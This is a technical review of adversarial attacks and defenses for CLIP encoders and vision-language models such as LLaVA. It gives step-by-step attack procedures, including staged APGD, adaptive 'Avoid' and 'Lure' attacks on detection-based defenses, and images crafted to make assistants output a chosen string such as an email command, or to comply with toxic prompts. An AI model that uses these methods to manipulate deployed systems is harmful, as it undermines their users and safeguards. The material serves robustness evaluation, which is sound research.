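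A 50-character caption can be edited in 101 places, the 50 characters and the 51 gaps around them. An alphabet of 100 characters therefore allows about 10,000 single edits. An evaluator could try them all and learn the exact robust accuracy for one edit, which is impossible with images. Two edits allow tens of millions of combinations, so an attack has to search selectively.

LEAF, the training method that the paper introduces, uses this search:

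1. Pick 50 random places in the sentence and try a space in each.
2. Keep the place where the space raises the loss most.
3. Try 50 random characters there and keep the one that raises the loss most.
4. Repeat from the first step if the attacker has another edit left.

Each edit in LEAF's search takes about 100 runs of the text encoder, regardless of sentence length. For evaluation, the paper uses a slower attack called Charmer, which tries every position in the sentence and then many characters at the 20 most promising positions. Attacking 128 sentences took 118 seconds with Charmer and 3 seconds with LEAF's search. In a short training run, LEAF's search gave 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 60.2% for Charmer. Neither search uses gradients, so obfuscated gradients don't affect either one, but both can still miss a harmful edit.

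A single edit can also change a sentence's meaning. Unrestricted attacks turned "bear" into "beer" and "stop" into "shop", and an encoder should give the edited sentences different embeddings from the originals. The paper therefore restricts some attacks to prevent them from creating new English words, accepting an edit only if it reduces the number of dictionary words in the sentence. This blocks "beer" but still allows words missing from the dictionary, such as "smurf". It would also allow deleting the space in "a white board", although a whiteboard is a different thing.

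Training works like FARE's. For each caption, training searches for the edit that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original encoder's embedding of the unedited caption, then reduces that distance. In a CLIP model with a FARE image encoder, training without the restriction on new words lowered clean ImageNet accuracy from 74.7% to 65.5%, while training with it lowered accuracy only to 72.6%. Without the restriction, training also pulls together words with different meanings, and the embeddings of the class prompts became more tightly clustered.

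The paper measured how far adversarial edits move the embeddings of captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. One restricted edit lowered the average cosine similarity to the original caption to 0.56 with CLIP's text encoder and 0.87 with LEAF's. Two edits lowered it to 0.33 and 0.73.

The next table shows the effect on two tasks with ViT-L/14. In AG-News, the model classifies a news text by choosing whichever of four topic images has the most similar embedding. In the search test, the model looks for the photograph that belongs to a caption, and the score is the percentage of captions for which the right photograph ranked first. The restriction against creating new words applied to edits in the search test but not in AG-News.

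| Image encoder / text encoder | AG-News, clean | AG-News, one edit | Search, clean | Search, one edit | Search, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP / CLIP | 74.4 | 44.7 | 49.1 | 37.3 | 30.7 |
| FARE / CLIP | 78.7 | 44.5 | – | – | – |
| CLIP / LEAF | 73.9 | 60.1 | – | – | – |
| FARE / LEAF | 78.0 | 63.2 | 48.7 | 45.1 | 40.2 |

A robust image encoder did not protect against edits to the text. LEAF raised accuracy under one edit by 15 to 19 points and hardly affected clean accuracy. Short texts are harder to protect. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, one edit lowered the standard pair of encoders' accuracy from 71.2% to 6.8% and the robust pair's from 71.9% to 23.2%.

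The search results probably overstate robustness, because the attack moved each caption towards one of three unrelated sentences, such as "This is an image of a pyramid", and didn't directly try to push the right photograph out of first place. The same character search could instead try to reduce the caption's similarity to the right photograph relative to its similarity to the closest wrong one, which would test the ranking itself.

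Each of these tests alters only the text or only the image. In the paper, the two robust encoders were trained separately and weren't tested against attacks that change both. An attacker who uploads both a picture and its caption can move both embeddings, and encoders that withstand each change alone may still fail when the two are combined.

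## Encoders inside vision-language models that write text

In a vision-language model, the head is a language model. A small network called a projector turns the encoder's output into vectors like those the language model receives for words, and the language model writes text about the image in response to a prompt. Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026), in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, attacked four open models in which the image encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. An attack through the whole system therefore takes far more computation per step than an attack on the encoder. The output can also be any text, so the evaluator has no list of classes to use to identify errors.

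### What counts as an error

The usual measure for captions is CIDEr, which compares the words and short phrases of a caption with several human captions of the same image and gives rare phrases more weight. Scores can exceed 100, and LLaVA scores 115.5 on clean photographs from COCO. Attacks lower the score by varying amounts, so an evaluator who wants to count the images on which an attack succeeded has to choose a cut-off. Benchmarks for questions about images, such as VQAv2, store ten people's answers to each question and give credit according to how many of them agree with the model.

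A targeted attack can have a much stricter definition of success. Schlarmann and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the attacker's exact string appeared in the output. Zini and colleagues instead used a second language model to check whether two descriptions had the same meaning. This method accepts paraphrases, but it may also classify two fair descriptions of the same picture as different. Testing it first on pairs of descriptions of unaltered images would show how often that happens.

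### From the text loss to the pixels

None of these measures has a usable gradient, because they all depend on the finished text. Attacks use the language model's training loss instead. Let y₁ to y_T be the tokens (words or parts of words) of a reference caption, q the prompt and z the altered image:

L(z) = −Σₜ log P( yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, z, q )

For each token, the model receives the reference's earlier tokens instead of its own output, so it doesn't have to generate anything and the loss is differentiable. If the model gives the three tokens of a caption probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the loss is −log 0.36, or 1.02. An altered image that lowers the first probability to 0.05 raises the loss to 3.32.

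Write A for the projector and h = A(φ(z)) for the vectors that enter the language model. The chain rule gives

∇L(z) = J_φᵀ J_Aᵀ ∇ₕL

Backpropagation through the language model gives ∇ₕL, the gradient of the loss with respect to the visual vectors. Multiplying by the projector's Jacobian J_A gives the gradient with respect to the encoder outputs, and multiplying that by the encoder's Jacobian J_φ gives the gradient with respect to the pixels. APGD can then use the pixel gradient to raise the loss on a reference caption or, in a targeted attack, to lower the loss on the attacker's string.

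The loss on a single reference caption is a poor guide for an attack, because a high loss doesn't guarantee a bad caption. If the reference is "a dog runs on a beach", an attack can make that sentence very unlikely while the model still writes "a brown dog playing in the sand", which is correct.

### The staged attack

Schlarmann and colleagues dealt with this by attacking every reference in turn and saving the expensive computation for images that were hard to break. For captions, the procedure is:

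1. Run APGD at half precision for 100 iterations against one of the image's five reference captions.
2. Generate a caption for the altered image. If its CIDEr score is below 10 on COCO, or below 2 on the Flickr30k collection, stop attacking that image.
3. Repeat with the other four references on the images that remain.
4. For the survivors, take the reference that led to the lowest score and run APGD against it again at single precision, starting from the altered image already found.

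Half precision saves time but loses gradient entries below about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which weakens the attack. The weaker attack is acceptable for images that are easy to attack. The cut-offs are below a tenth of LLaVA's clean scores, so differences between COCO results that are both under 10 mean little.

For questions, the references are the five most common human answers, and an image drops out only when the model's answer earns no credit. Two targeted attacks at single precision follow, towards the answers "Maybe" and "Word". On TextVQA, whose questions require reading text in the image, the only target is "Maybe". Presumably these attacks work because almost no question has either target as an accepted answer, whereas an untargeted attack may just replace one accepted answer with another.

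The table shows the results for LLaVA on 500 attacked images per dataset. Only the encoder changes between rows.

| Encoder | COCO, clean | COCO, 2/255 | COCO, 4/255 | VQAv2, clean | VQAv2, 2/255 | VQAv2, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 115.5 | 4.0 | 3.1 | 74.5 | 2.9 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA-2 | 98.4 | 44.2 | 30.3 | 66.9 | 33.8 | 21.8 |
| FARE-2 | 109.9 | 53.6 | 31.0 | 71.7 | 34.9 | 23.0 |
| TeCoA-4 | 88.3 | 50.9 | 35.3 | 63.2 | 41.0 | 31.7 |
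| FARE-4 | 102.4 | 57.1 | 40.9 | 68.3 | 40.7 | 30.5 |

Under attack, FARE-4 produces the best captions and does about as well as TeCoA-4 at answering questions, where a one-point gap on 500 questions could easily be chance. It still loses 60% of its caption score at 4/255, and its accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading text in images, falls from 27.6% to 10.9%.

### How attack strength changed the verdict

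Schlarmann and colleagues used OpenFlamingo and 200 images to compare the staged attack with one that two of them had published in 2023. On COCO at 2/255, the FARE-4 version scored 67.9 under the older attack and 30.4 under the staged one. Its clean score was 74.1, so an evaluator using only the older attack would have concluded that the perturbation lowered the score by less than a tenth. The staged attack was also faster, taking 40 minutes on average, while the older one took over five hours.

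The undefended encoder's results barely showed this, because its scores of 5.7 under the older attack and 1.3 under the new one both mean that the model is broken. An attack that breaks a standard encoder may still be far too weak to test a robust one.

The improvement probably comes from trying several references and continuing from the best one found, although the attacks being compared differ in several ways. Extra precision can't explain it, because the older attack already ran at single precision.

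The number of iterations mattered just as much for exact target strings. The six targets included a false claim about vaccines, an instruction to visit a link and a command that would make an assistant send an email. With 500 iterations at 2/255, the attack on LLaVA with standard CLIP succeeded in 59.3% of 150 attempts, ranging from 7 of 25 images for one target to all 25 for another. It succeeded every time with 10,000 iterations at 2/255 or 500 iterations at 4/255.

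The attack with 10,000 iterations never succeeded against FARE-4 or TeCoA-4 at either bound. With zero successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2%. Also, 10,000 iterations are known to be enough only for the undefended model.

### Robust encoders in LLaVA at larger perturbations

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) tested the 2024 encoders harder and compared them with encoders from much larger adversarial training runs. AdvXLCLIP was trained on attacked images paired with texts from the web, as in CLIP. AdvXL adds adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet. The suffixes L, H and G indicate increasing size, and AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture as the CLIP encoder that LLaVA normally uses. Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA with the new encoders and retrained FARE-4 at a higher resolution,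 336 by 336 pixels.

The table gives the average CIDEr score on COCO and Flickr30k. "Single" is APGD against one reference caption at half precision, and "staged" is the sequence described above.

| Encoder | Clean | 4/255, single | 8/255, single | 8/255, staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 100.3 | 9.6 | 5.1 | 1.1 |
| ViT-B/16, adversarially trained on ImageNet only | 54.3 | 36.6 | 20.3 | 7.3 |
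| FARE-4 | 87.6 | 55.0 | 39.0 | 13.0 |
| AdvXL-H | 82.9 | 70.7 | 54.7 | 32.9 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | 96.1 | 81.5 | 64.1 | 41.6 |
| AdvXLCLIP-H | 100.0 | 86.8 | 69.6 | 44.2 |

On four question-answering datasets, the staged attack at 8/255 left an average accuracy of 0% for CLIP, 14.2% for FARE-4 and 25.9% for AdvXLCLIP-L.

Much of the difference between the encoders appears only under the stronger attack. AdvXLCLIP-L scores 1.6 times as high as FARE-4 under a single APGD run at 8/255, and 3.2 times as high under the staged attack. Switching from the single run to the staged attack lowers FARE-4's score by two thirds and AdvXLCLIP-L's by about a third.

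FARE-4's low score doesn't seem to come from a poor fit with the language model. In a separate experiment, Malik and colleagues fully fine-tuned LLaVA's language model around each encoder. FARE-4 then scored 18.0 on COCO under the staged attack at 8/255, compared with 17.9 in the main test.

Malik and colleagues conclude that training on image-text pairs matters more than scale, but their experiment can't separate the two because the ImageNet-only encoder is smaller and saw far less data. AdvXL-H and AdvXLCLIP-H make a cleaner comparison because they differ mainly in the final ImageNet training. The version without that training scores 11 points higher under the staged attack, so specialising on classification apparently made the encoder less useful to a language model. These results don't show that FARE is a worse method for the amount of training it uses, since it needs only two epochs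 on ImageNet.

FARE-4 only partly resisted targeted attacks at ε = 4/255 in a test with three target strings, 25 images and 10,000 iterations, and most attacks succeeded at 8/255. It had resisted every targeted attack in the 2024 tests, but that result didn't extend to a larger ε or, it seems, to the retrained encoder at the higher resolution.

Tests with harmful requests, in which the attacker optimises one image to make the model comply with or continue toxic prompts, are less conclusive. Schlarmann and colleagues found that an image at 16/255 raised the number of harmful answers from 12 to 24 out of 40 with CLIP, but only from 13 to 15 with FARE-4. They cautioned that their test might overestimate robustness. Malik and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts. With CLIP, 573 answers were toxic at 16/255 but only 503 at 64/255. Since a larger ε can't make a model safer, the attack at 64/255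 must have missed more effective images. At 128/255, FARE-4 produced more toxic answers than CLIP (626 against 541).

### Transfer between models that share an encoder

OpenFlamingo and LLaVA both use CLIP's encoder but have different language models and connecting layers. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial COCO images against OpenFlamingo at 4/255 and tested them on LLaVA, whose score fell from 115.5 to 25.5. Images made against LLaVA lowered OpenFlamingo's score from 79.7 to 8.3. When FARE-4 replaced CLIP in the target model, the same images caused no noticeable drop in score.

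Malik and colleagues ran the complementary test, with one language model and different encoders. The table shows COCO scores at 8/255. Rows list the encoder used to make the images, and columns list the encoder in the model that received them.

| Images made on | CLIP | FARE-4 | AdvXL-H | AdvXL-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean) | 126.5 | 117.9 | 108.4 | 110.4 |
| CLIP | 2.0 | 114.1 | 108.4 | 109.8 |
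| FARE-4 | 44.9 | 19.1 | 105.3 | 104.6 |
| AdvXL-H | 111.8 | 96.6 | 44.1 | 95.1 |
| AdvXL-G | 113.8 | 100.2 | 93.1 | 46.6 |

It helps an attacker a great deal to have the same encoder as the target system, but hardly at all to have the same language model. A company that connects a frozen public encoder to a secret language model is therefore hiding the part that matters less to an attacker. Schlarmann and colleagues draw the same conclusion for closed systems. A fair test of such a system must assume that the attacker knows the encoder.

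An attack can sometimes succeed without using the target model's own encoder. In *VEAttack*, Mei, Wang and colleagues (2025) used one encoder to make adversarial images at 16/255, then tested them on models with other encoders. Images made on standard CLIP lowered MiniGPT-4's caption score from 96.7 to 55.2, and images made on FARE-4 lowered it to 8.9. Qwen-VL's score fell from 138.5 to 131.2 with the CLIP images and to 101.4 with the FARE-4 images. Mei and colleagues conclude that attacks made on robust encoders generally transfer better, because small, model-specific changes don't work on those encoders. The table above supports this for FARE-4 but not for AdvXL, whose images barely harm the CLIP model. FARE-4 began as a copy of CLIP, which may be why its images transfer to CLIP so well. An evaluator without access to a system's encoder should try several surrogates, including robust ones.

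### Whether an encoder-only test predicts the whole system

If an encoder is undefended, attacking it alone works nearly as well as attacking the whole model. Mei and colleagues used 100 PGD steps to lower the cosine similarity between clean and attacked patch tokens, without running the language model. The table compares this attack with attacks through all of LLaVA at a perturbation limit of 4/255. Times are in hours for the full COCO test set, and those for the two whole-model attacks are estimated from a subset.

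| Attack | COCO | TextVQA | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 115.5 | 37.1 | – |
| Single APGD, whole model | 13.1 | 8.1 | 25.5 |
| Staged attack, whole model | 3.1 | 0.0 | 41.9 |
| Encoder only | 7.1 | 10.1 | 8.5 |

Mei and colleagues also prove that a linear projector can't cancel such an attack if the projector's smallest singular value, σ, is above zero. When the patch tokens move by Δ, the language model's input moves by at least σΔ. The proof doesn't cover whether the model's answer changes.

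On the question-answering benchmark VQAv2, the encoder-only attack reduced accuracy to 38.4%, and the staged attack reduced it to zero. A language model can still guess many answers from the question alone, so to reach zero the attack has to push the model towards wrong answers, which requires gradients from the text loss.

Newer models are just as easy to attack. Zini and colleagues attacked the encoders of Qwen2.5-VL, Granite-Vision, FastVLM and Phi-3.5-Vision, using 50 steps at ε = 0.05 of the pixel range, about 13/255. According to the judge, at least 93% of images got a description with a different meaning. Targeted attacks, which try to make the model describe a chosen other image, succeeded far less often, from 2% for Phi-3.5-Vision to 41% for Granite-Vision. Zini and colleagues call Phi-3.5-Vision highly robust to targeted attacks. That claim is poorly supported, because the success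 rate against the model fell to 1.6% when ε was four times as large, which again suggests that the attack was too weak.

The encoder-only attack gives seriously misleading results on robust encoders. At 8/255, it left LLaVA with FARE-4 at 48.6 on COCO, while the staged attack left the same combination at 40.9 with half the perturbation. Mei and colleagues' own transfer results show that the encoder-only attack on FARE-4 missed more damaging images, since images made on TeCoA-4 lowered the FARE-4 model to 25.1. The pattern was the same with OpenFlamingo, which scored 22.6 on images made on TeCoA-4 and 36.4 on images made on FARE-4. An attacker who has FARE-4's weights can also use images made on TeCoA-4, so 48.6 is not a fair measure of FARE-4's robustness.

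A classification test on the encoder is not enough to judge the robustness of a vision-language model that uses it. Under attack at 2/255, TeCoA-2 and FARE-2 have almost the same average zero-shot accuracy, but inside LLaVA their average scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets are 28.3 and 33.2. FARE-2 scores higher because it reduces LLaVA's performance less even without an attack.

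Malik and colleagues propose a different encoder-only test for choosing an encoder before the compute-intensive training of a full system. The test learns a linear map W that brings the encoder's embedding φ(x) close to CLIP's embedding of the same image. It then classifies Wφ(x) with CLIP's text prompts under ten PGD steps at 1/255. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G did well on this test and ImageNet-only encoders did badly. This matches their order inside LLaVA, though Malik and colleagues report full LLaVA results for only three of the robust encoders they tested this way. The test looks useful for discarding unsuitable encoders, but there is too little evidence to use it to predict robustness.

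### Inner layers and further training

LLaVA uses tokens from the encoder's second-last layer rather than its final embedding, so a fair test has to attack the embeddings at that layer. When Mei and colleagues attacked only the class token at 4/255, LLaVA's COCO score stayed at 25.5. Attacking the class and patch tokens together lowered it to 10.5, and attacking the patch tokens alone lowered it to 7.1.

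The choice of distance mattered even more. Attacking the patch tokens with Euclidean distance left a score of 39.6, compared with 7.1 for cosine similarity, even though LLaVA uses the tokens without normalizing their length. Mei and colleagues suggest that Euclidean distance may concentrate the change in a few entries to which the projector is insensitive. An evaluator should run the attack with both distances.

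FARE's loss covers only the class token, so it is somewhat surprising that FARE protects LLaVA at all. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) offers a possible explanation. It finds that the robustness gained from adversarial fine-tuning is largely in the encoder's shallow layers. All tokens pass through those layers, so patch tokens would benefit too.

Many defenses still train the encoder once and insert it into an unchanged language model, as *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) does with LLaVA. Malik and colleagues tested continuing adversarial training inside the full system, using three PGD steps at 4/255 on the text loss. This failed when they started from standard CLIP. The average clean caption score fell from 100.3 to 54.8, and the score under the staged attack at 8/255 was zero.

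The same training was applied to a system built on AdvXLCLIP-L. With the encoder frozen and only the projector and language model trained, it raised the caption score under the staged attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and question accuracy from 25.9% to 30.2%. When the encoder was trained too, the caption score under attack fell to 35.1, lower than with no adversarial training of the full system, although clean scores were slightly higher. An encoder may therefore lose its measured robustness when it is trained further inside a larger system, even if that training is adversarial, so the evaluator has to repeat the attack on the final weights.

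Adding a second, weaker encoder can also undo the protection. LLaVA with AdvXL-G alone scored 93.2 on COCO under a single APGD run at 4/255. It scored 18.1 with AdvXL-G and standard CLIP side by side, close to the 12.4 it scored with CLIP alone. The attacker only had to corrupt the weaker encoder's output, and the language model didn't learn to rely on the other one.

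## Defenses that act at inference and the attacks they require

Adversarial fine-tuning takes extra training and usually lowers clean accuracy. Since 2025, many researchers have instead left CLIP's weights alone and tried to undo an attack at inference, by changing the image, its embedding or the text prompts. Their papers report some of the highest robust accuracies published for CLIP, with little loss on clean images. Many of these figures come from tests against an attacker who doesn't know the defense exists. Where researchers have tested an attacker who does know, robust accuracy has fallen sharply.

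### Counterattacking the image

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, proposed answering an attack with a second one. Their method, test-time counterattacks (TTC), handles each incoming image x as follows:

1. Add random noise n that changes each pixel value by at most 4/255.
2. Measure how far the noise moved the embedding, relative to the embedding's length: r = ‖φ(x + n) − φ(x)‖ / ‖φ(x)‖.
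3. If r is at least 0.2, treat the image as clean and classify the noisy copy.
4. Otherwise, start from that noise and take a few gradient steps that maximise ‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖, keeping δ within 4/255.
5. Add a weighted average of the successive values of δ to the image and classify the result. With two steps, the weights are 0.02 for the starting noise, 0.12 for the first step and 0.87 for the second.

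In step 4, the defender runs an ordinary embedding attack. This moves the embedding away from where the attacker put it, but nothing directs it back towards its clean position.

Step 3 relies on what Xing and colleagues call "false stability". In their measurements, small random noise moved the embeddings of attacked images less than those of clean ones. They explain that an attack follows the direction in which the classification loss rises fastest, and random noise hardly points in that direction. The explanation assumes an attacker who only maximises the classification loss.

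Raising the threshold improves robustness but lowers clean accuracy. At ε = 1/255, average robust accuracy was 18.1% with a threshold of 0.1, 39.2% with 0.2, and 44.5% with 0.4, while average clean accuracy was 61.5%, 59.8%, and 47.8%, respectively. Xing and colleagues used two steps against attacks at 1/255 and five against attacks at 4/255, so the user needs to know the attacker's budget in advance to choose the number of steps. Five steps cut clean accuracy on ImageNet from 59.7% to 34.0%.

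### Correcting the embedding

*ATAC* modifies an image's embedding, φ(x), and leaves the image unchanged. It encodes the image and five altered copies, one mirrored and four rotated by 15 or 30 degrees in either direction. It subtracts φ(x) from each copy's embedding to get five drift vectors, then averages them into a mean drift d. The consistency score c is the average cosine similarity between the five drift vectors and d. If c exceeds 0.85, the method replaces φ(x) with φ(x) + 7d. Otherwise, it keeps φ(x).

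The reasoning is that rotating or mirroring an attacked image partly breaks the attack, so all five embeddings drift back the same way. The copies of a clean image drift in scattered directions, which keeps c low. (The printed formula subtracts in the opposite order, which would push the embedding further from the copies. This is presumably a sign error.)

The toy pet sorter shows how strong this correction is. Its clean dog photograph has the embedding (0.80, 0.60, 0), where the first entry is the "dog" score and the second the "cat" score. Suppose an attack moves the embedding to (0.60, 0.80, 0), and the embeddings of the altered copies average (0.66, 0.74, 0). Every copy may still score higher for "cat" than for "dog", but the mean drift is (0.06, −0.06, 0), and adding seven times that to the attacked embedding gives (1.02, 0.38, 0). Once this is rescaled to length 1, "dog" leads by 0.59,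 compared with 0.20 in the clean photograph.

### Tuning the prompts

Robust test-time prompt tuning (R-TPT; Sheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adapts the text prompt to each image. It makes 64 randomly altered views of the image and keeps those with the most confident predictions. It then takes one training step on four adjustable prompt vectors, which start as the embeddings of the words "a photo of a", to make the predictions on those views more confident.

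An older method, TPT, minimised the entropy (a measure of uncertainty) of the mean prediction across views. Sheng and colleagues show that this entropy equals the average entropy of the individual predictions plus their average divergence from the mean. If one view gives "dog" 90% and another gives it 10%, each prediction has an entropy of 0.33 and diverges from the 50% mean by 0.37, which add up to the mean prediction's entropy of 0.69. R-TPT drops the divergence term because minimising it pulls all the views towards agreement, even when the attacked original has corrupted the mean.

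Finally, R-TPT averages the predictions of all the random views, giving more weight to views whose embeddings have close neighbours. Averaging accounts for nearly all of the gain in robustness. In an ablation on a smaller CLIP model, prompt tuning alone raised average robust accuracy from 2.4% to 3.6%, plain averaging alone raised it to 41.3%, and the full method reached 45.8%. R-TPT is also slow. *ATAC* reports that on 1,000 images, undefended CLIP took about 4 seconds, ATAC 18, TTC 21 and R-TPT 916.

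### Three tests that often share a name

A sentence such as "56% accuracy under AutoAttack" can describe three quite different tests.

| Test | Source of the attacker's gradient | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Images made on the undefended encoder | The encoder alone | The defense undoes attacks that ignore it |
| Standard suite run on the defended system | Whatever the software can differentiate | Little, unless the gradients are sound |
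| Attack that models the defense | Encoder and defense, with substitutes for steps that have no gradient | The best attack tried so far failed |

The second test may not be a white-box test, although it sounds like one. TTC's threshold is a yes-or-no decision, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. Many implementations also treat the result of an inner optimisation as a constant, so the gradient does not reflect how the counterattack will respond. R-TPT's random views give a different gradient on every run. All three are forms of obfuscated gradients.

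Two other defenses have main results for AutoAttack. *FPT-Noise* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how far the embedding moves under weak noise (4/255) and strong noise (32/255). It uses the difference to set the strength of a counterattack like TTC's, then averages over flipped and cropped copies. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (CSR; Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares an image's embedding with that of a blurred copy. If their cosine similarity is below 0.85, CSR takes three gradient steps that move the image's embedding towards that of the blurred copy and away from its own starting point.

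| Defense | Robust accuracy (%) | ε | Datasets | Attack | Images made on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 39.2 | 1/255 | 16 | PGD, 10 steps | Encoder alone |
| R-TPT | 41.2 | 4/255 | 8 | PGD, 100 steps | Encoder alone |
| ATAC | 80.9 | 4/255 | 13 | PGD, 10 steps | Encoder alone |
| FPT-Noise | 56.9 | 1/255 | 16 | AutoAttack | Not specified |
| CSR | 66.4 | 4/255 | 6 | AutoAttack's APGD, 50 steps | Probably standard CLIP |

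Xing et al. and Sheng et al. state that their attacker doesn't know about the defense. The R-TPT average is also wrong, because the table repeats each method's clean accuracy as its robust accuracy on the aircraft dataset, even for undefended CLIP. On the other seven datasets, robust accuracy averages 43.7% for R-TPT and 0% for undefended CLIP.

Deng and colleagues report that FPT-Noise raises CLIP's accuracy under AutoAttack from 0.07% to 56.86%. They used the standard version of AutoAttack but don't specify whether they ran it on the defended system or on CLIP alone. In their PGD test, the attacker was unaware of the defense. That weaker attack still reduced accuracy to 55.1%, lower than AutoAttack did at the same ε, so AutoAttack can't have been working well against this defense. Their comparison with other defenses is also flawed, because the AutoAttack figures for Hedge Defense are identical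 to undefended CLIP's on every dataset.

CSR's 66.4% covers only the six datasets of general objects. It averaged 60.3% on fine-grained classes, 34.2% on scenes and 32.6% on specialised images, and 52.4% over all 16 datasets. Nie and colleagues don't specify in their main results which system the attack ran on. Most likely, they made the adversarial images on standard CLIP and showed the same ones to every system. In their tests on the same six datasets, the fine-tuned encoder FARE fell only from 66.6% to 65.4% under AutoAttack at 4/255, but it lost about half of its accuracy when Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it directly at that ε. If so, the 66.4% measures CSR's accuracy against attackers who don't know about it, and isn't comparable with results from direct attacks on fine-tuned encoders.

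### Accuracies that cannot be right

An attacker can always leave an image unchanged, so true robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy. Yet ATAC's average accuracy was 80.9% under attack and 60.2% on clean images. On Country211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken, its accuracy was 65.6% under attack and 16.5% on clean images. CSR's accuracy was also higher under attack in some cases, including on the two scene datasets, where it averaged 43.8% under PGD at 4/255 and 39.8% on clean images.

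True robust accuracy can't rise as the perturbation bound ε grows, yet ATAC's measured average on six datasets rose from 81.4% at ε = 4/255 to 88.7% at ε = 127.5/255. The larger bound is enough to turn every photograph into the same uniform gray, so no classifier's true robust accuracy could be better than guessing there.

*ATAC* acknowledges the first anomaly and investigates its cause. An untargeted attack pushes the embedding directly away from the correct class, so the direction of the push reveals the correct label, and ATAC recovers it by reversing the push. As expected, attacks that revealed less about the label were harder to correct. On the same six datasets, stopping PGD as soon as the plain encoder made a mistake lowered ATAC's accuracy from 81.4% to 54.1%. Maximising embedding distance without using the label lowered it to 37.5%, and aiming for a particular wrong class lowered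 it to 35.4%, so more than half of the apparent robustness came from the choice of attack objective. None of these attacks used any knowledge of ATAC.

### Building an adaptive attack

Let D be everything the defense does to an image before classification. The attacker wants the image z within ε of x that maximises L(φ(D(z)), y), where y is the correct label. Finding z generally requires four changes to ordinary PGD.

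The attacker's gradient has to pass through the defense D as well as φ. If D computes a counterattack with its own gradient steps, as TTC and CSR do, an exact calculation needs second derivatives, which take a lot of memory. The attacker can more simply recompute the counterattack at every iteration and treat it as a constant when taking the gradient. This gradient ignores how the counterattack would respond to the next small change, but recomputing the counterattack at the next iteration corrects for that.

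**Replace steps that have no gradient.** A hard threshold becomes a smooth one. For ATAC, the adaptive attack multiplies the correction by

g = 1 / (1 + exp(−40(c − 0.85)))

The factor is 0.002 at a consistency of 0.70, 0.5 at 0.85 and 0.998 at 1.00. This substitute is close to the original rule, but the attacker can use it to see which way to move c. The evaluator uses it only to find the image and must then test that image on the real defense with its hard threshold.

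Preprocessing can remove the gradient. Dithering, for example, reduces each color channel to a few brightness values and spreads the rounding errors over neighbouring pixels. With eight values spaced about 36 levels apart, changing one pixel value by a single level usually changes nothing in the output, so APGD has no gradient to follow. The attacker's changes still affect the output, because raising a whole region by 4 levels makes about one in nine of its pixels jump to the next brightness value, which raises the region's average by about 4 levels. Since the dithered image follows the original on average, an attacker can run the real dithering in the forward pass and treat it as the identity in the backward pass. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner broke several defenses with this kind of substitution in 2018. A high score for a dithering defense under unmodified AutoAttack is therefore weak evidence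 of robustness until someone has also tried this substitution.

If the defense adds noise or picks random views, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. Averaging 20 draws reduces the random error by a factor of about 4.5. The attacker then needs to test the final image on several fresh draws, because it may have succeeded by luck. TTC and R-TPT require this averaging, but ATAC doesn't because its five copies are the same every time.

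A sensible first attack on R-TPT would skip the prompt tuning, which contributes little, and maximise the average loss over random views of the image.

**Put the detection statistic in the objective.** When a defense first decides whether an image looks attacked, the attacker can control that decision. *ATAC* tests two strategies. "Avoid" tries to fool the plain encoder while making the image look clean, so that the defense leaves it alone. "Lure" makes the image look attacked on purpose and looks for a change that the correction will turn into an error. For ATAC, the two objectives are

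Avoid: L(φ(z), y) − c

Lure: L(corrected embedding, y) + c

The toy pet sorter shows why Lure can be effective. Suppose the attacker leaves the dog photograph's own embedding at (0.80, 0.60, 0) but alters the image so that its rotated and mirrored copies average (0.70, 0.71, 0). The mean drift is then (−0.10, 0.11, 0). If the five drifts agree, ATAC adds seven times the mean drift to the embedding and gets (0.10, 1.37, 0), which is clearly "cat". Without the defense, the sorter would have answered "dog". Multiplying the drift by seven helps against a naive attacker, but an informed attacker can use it to turn a small drift into a wrong answer.

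### TTC and ATAC against informed attackers

Xing and colleagues acknowledge that an informed attacker might break TTC and write down a suitable attack. They approximate the counterattack by a single step,

D(z) ≈ z + δ₀ + η ∇_δ ‖φ(z + δ₀) − φ(z)‖

where δ₀ is the starting noise, η is the step size and the gradient is taken with respect to the noise. The attacker runs PGD on L(φ(D(z)), y). The formula covers the first change above and, if the attacker averages over δ₀, the third. It leaves out the threshold r, so the attacker has no control over whether the counterattack runs at all. Xing and colleagues give no results for it.

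*ATAC* reports results for a stronger version of the attack that adds r to the objective, uses a smooth threshold and averages over noise. In the Avoid variant, the attacker raises r so that the image passes as clean. In the Lure variant, the attacker lowers r to trigger the counterattack and maximises the loss after it. The table gives robust accuracy in percent, averaged over six datasets, at ε = 4/255.

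| Attack | TTC | ATAC |
|---|---|---|
| PGD that ignores the defense | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Avoid | 2.8 | 24.3 |
| Lure | 1.3 | 7.2 |

TTC and ATAC each lose more than nine tenths of their measured robustness. A small part of TTC's loss may come from a weaker defense, because the settings listed for the adaptive test limit its counterattack to 2/255, half the size used for the 16.5% result.

The remaining 7.2% robustness, which the paper calls "nontrivial", is probably an overestimate. The table reports the two adaptive attacks separately, so the share of images that survive both can't be more than 7.2% and may well be less. Both attacks took only ten steps and gave the detection statistic a fixed weight. More steps, several random starts and different weights would probably lower the figure further. The percentages are also consistent with a test set of only 240 images per dataset, so differences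 of a few points on single datasets mean little.

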